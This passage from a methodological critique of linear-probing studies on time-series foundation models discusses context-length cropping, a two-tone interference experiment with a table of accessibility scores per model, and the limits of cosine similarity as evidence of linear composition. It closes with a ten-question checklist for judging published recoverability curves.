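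Pandey and colleagues' experiment on context length has the same weakness. They cropped the inputs to between 25% and 100% of their length and applied the probes they had already trained. The deeper layers improved more as the context grew, and they attribute this to longer-range dynamics. But cropping a trend to a quarter of its length multiplies the variance of its least-squares slope by 64, which raises the error floor. The shorter inputs may also shift the hidden states, an effect that refitting the probes at each length would remove.

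### Jointly varying parameters with refitted probes

Yang and colleagues ran a closer test of interference. They measured how accessible the frequency of a slow oscillation was, first alone and then with a faster oscillation added, and trained probes for each setting. The slow oscillation completed 2 to 8 cycles per input and the fast one 10 to 26, so the target frequency was unambiguous.

| Model | One tone | Two tones | Implied error with two tones |
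|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 2% |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 0.987 | 3% |
| Toto | 0.998 | 0.973 | 5% |
| Time-MoE | 0.998 | 0.965 | 7% |
| Timer-XL | 0.999 | 0.963 | 7% |
| TTM-R2 | 0.989 | 0.911 | 17% |
| Moirai | 0.983 | 0.857 | 27% |

The last column is a percentage of the parameter's variance, assuming the predictions have the right offset and scale. Accessibility fell by at most 0.033 in six models and by 0.036 to 0.126 in Timer-XL, TTM-R2 and Moirai. Most of the information therefore remained linearly accessible, although accessibility fell in every model.

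The choice of score affects how serious the loss looks. Time-MoE's accessibility fell by only 0.033, but its implied error rose from about 0.4% of the variance to 7%. The same result would look like a severe breakdown on a plot of mean squared error.

The results also do not rule out interference for other pairs of concepts or in the original Chronos and MOMENT, which Yang and colleagues did not test. A second tone can interfere with the forecast more than with the probe. In Toto, adding one reduced accessibility by 0.025 and reduced the forecast's response to a change in the slow frequency from 1.03 to 0.82.

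### "Interference" and linear composition in the same paper

In their conclusion, Pandey and colleagues report "strong linear compositional properties across most layers and concept pairs". This result comes from a different experiment than the interference described in the abstract, which it seems to contradict. They added the pooled vectors of two single-concept series and compared the sum with the vector of the combined series. In Chronos, the cosine similarity was close to 1 at most layers, although the match was weaker for sinusoids paired with a level shift.

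The two conclusions can both be true. In the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$, composition is perfectly linear and the original probe still fails. But that failure would not show that the concepts interfere in the network, so "interference" would be the wrong word for it.

A cosine near 1 is also weak evidence of linear composition, because hidden states often share a large average vector. Suppose the three vectors share a component of length 10 and each adds its own component of length 1, with all four components at right angles to each other. The cosine between the sum of the first two vectors and the third is then 0.99, even though they have only the shared component in common. Subtracting that component first gives a cosine of 0. Comparing each sum with the wrong mixtures would be another good control. If those cosines were also close to 1, the experiment would provide almost no evidence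 about composition.

Pandey and colleagues call for nonlinear probes of controlled capacity, which could show whether frequency is present in a nonlinear form, and for causal probes, which could test whether either model uses these parameters. Neither would replace the missing baselines or refitted probes.

### A checklist for any published curve

Mavani and colleagues recommend that "a claim should go no further than the comparisons it passes". These questions apply that rule to a recoverability curve:

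1. What exactly is the parameter, over what range does it vary, and is it still recoverable after the model rescales its input?
2. Is the error a share of the parameter's variance, and how close is it to the error floor?
3. Did the researchers keep the test series out of every choice of layer, penalty and readout?
4. Does the curve keep its shape with twice as many training series and a different way of pooling positions?
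5. Do the hidden states beat the raw series and simple hand-built features?
6. Do they beat untrained copies of the same network?
7. Could the probe have learned the task by itself, and did a suitable control task test this?
8. Are the differences between layers or models larger than the variation between datasets and, for claims about an architecture, between training seeds?
9. If the researchers applied a probe to new kinds of series, did they also refit it?
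10. If they claim that the network uses the parameter, what did they change, and how did the output respond?
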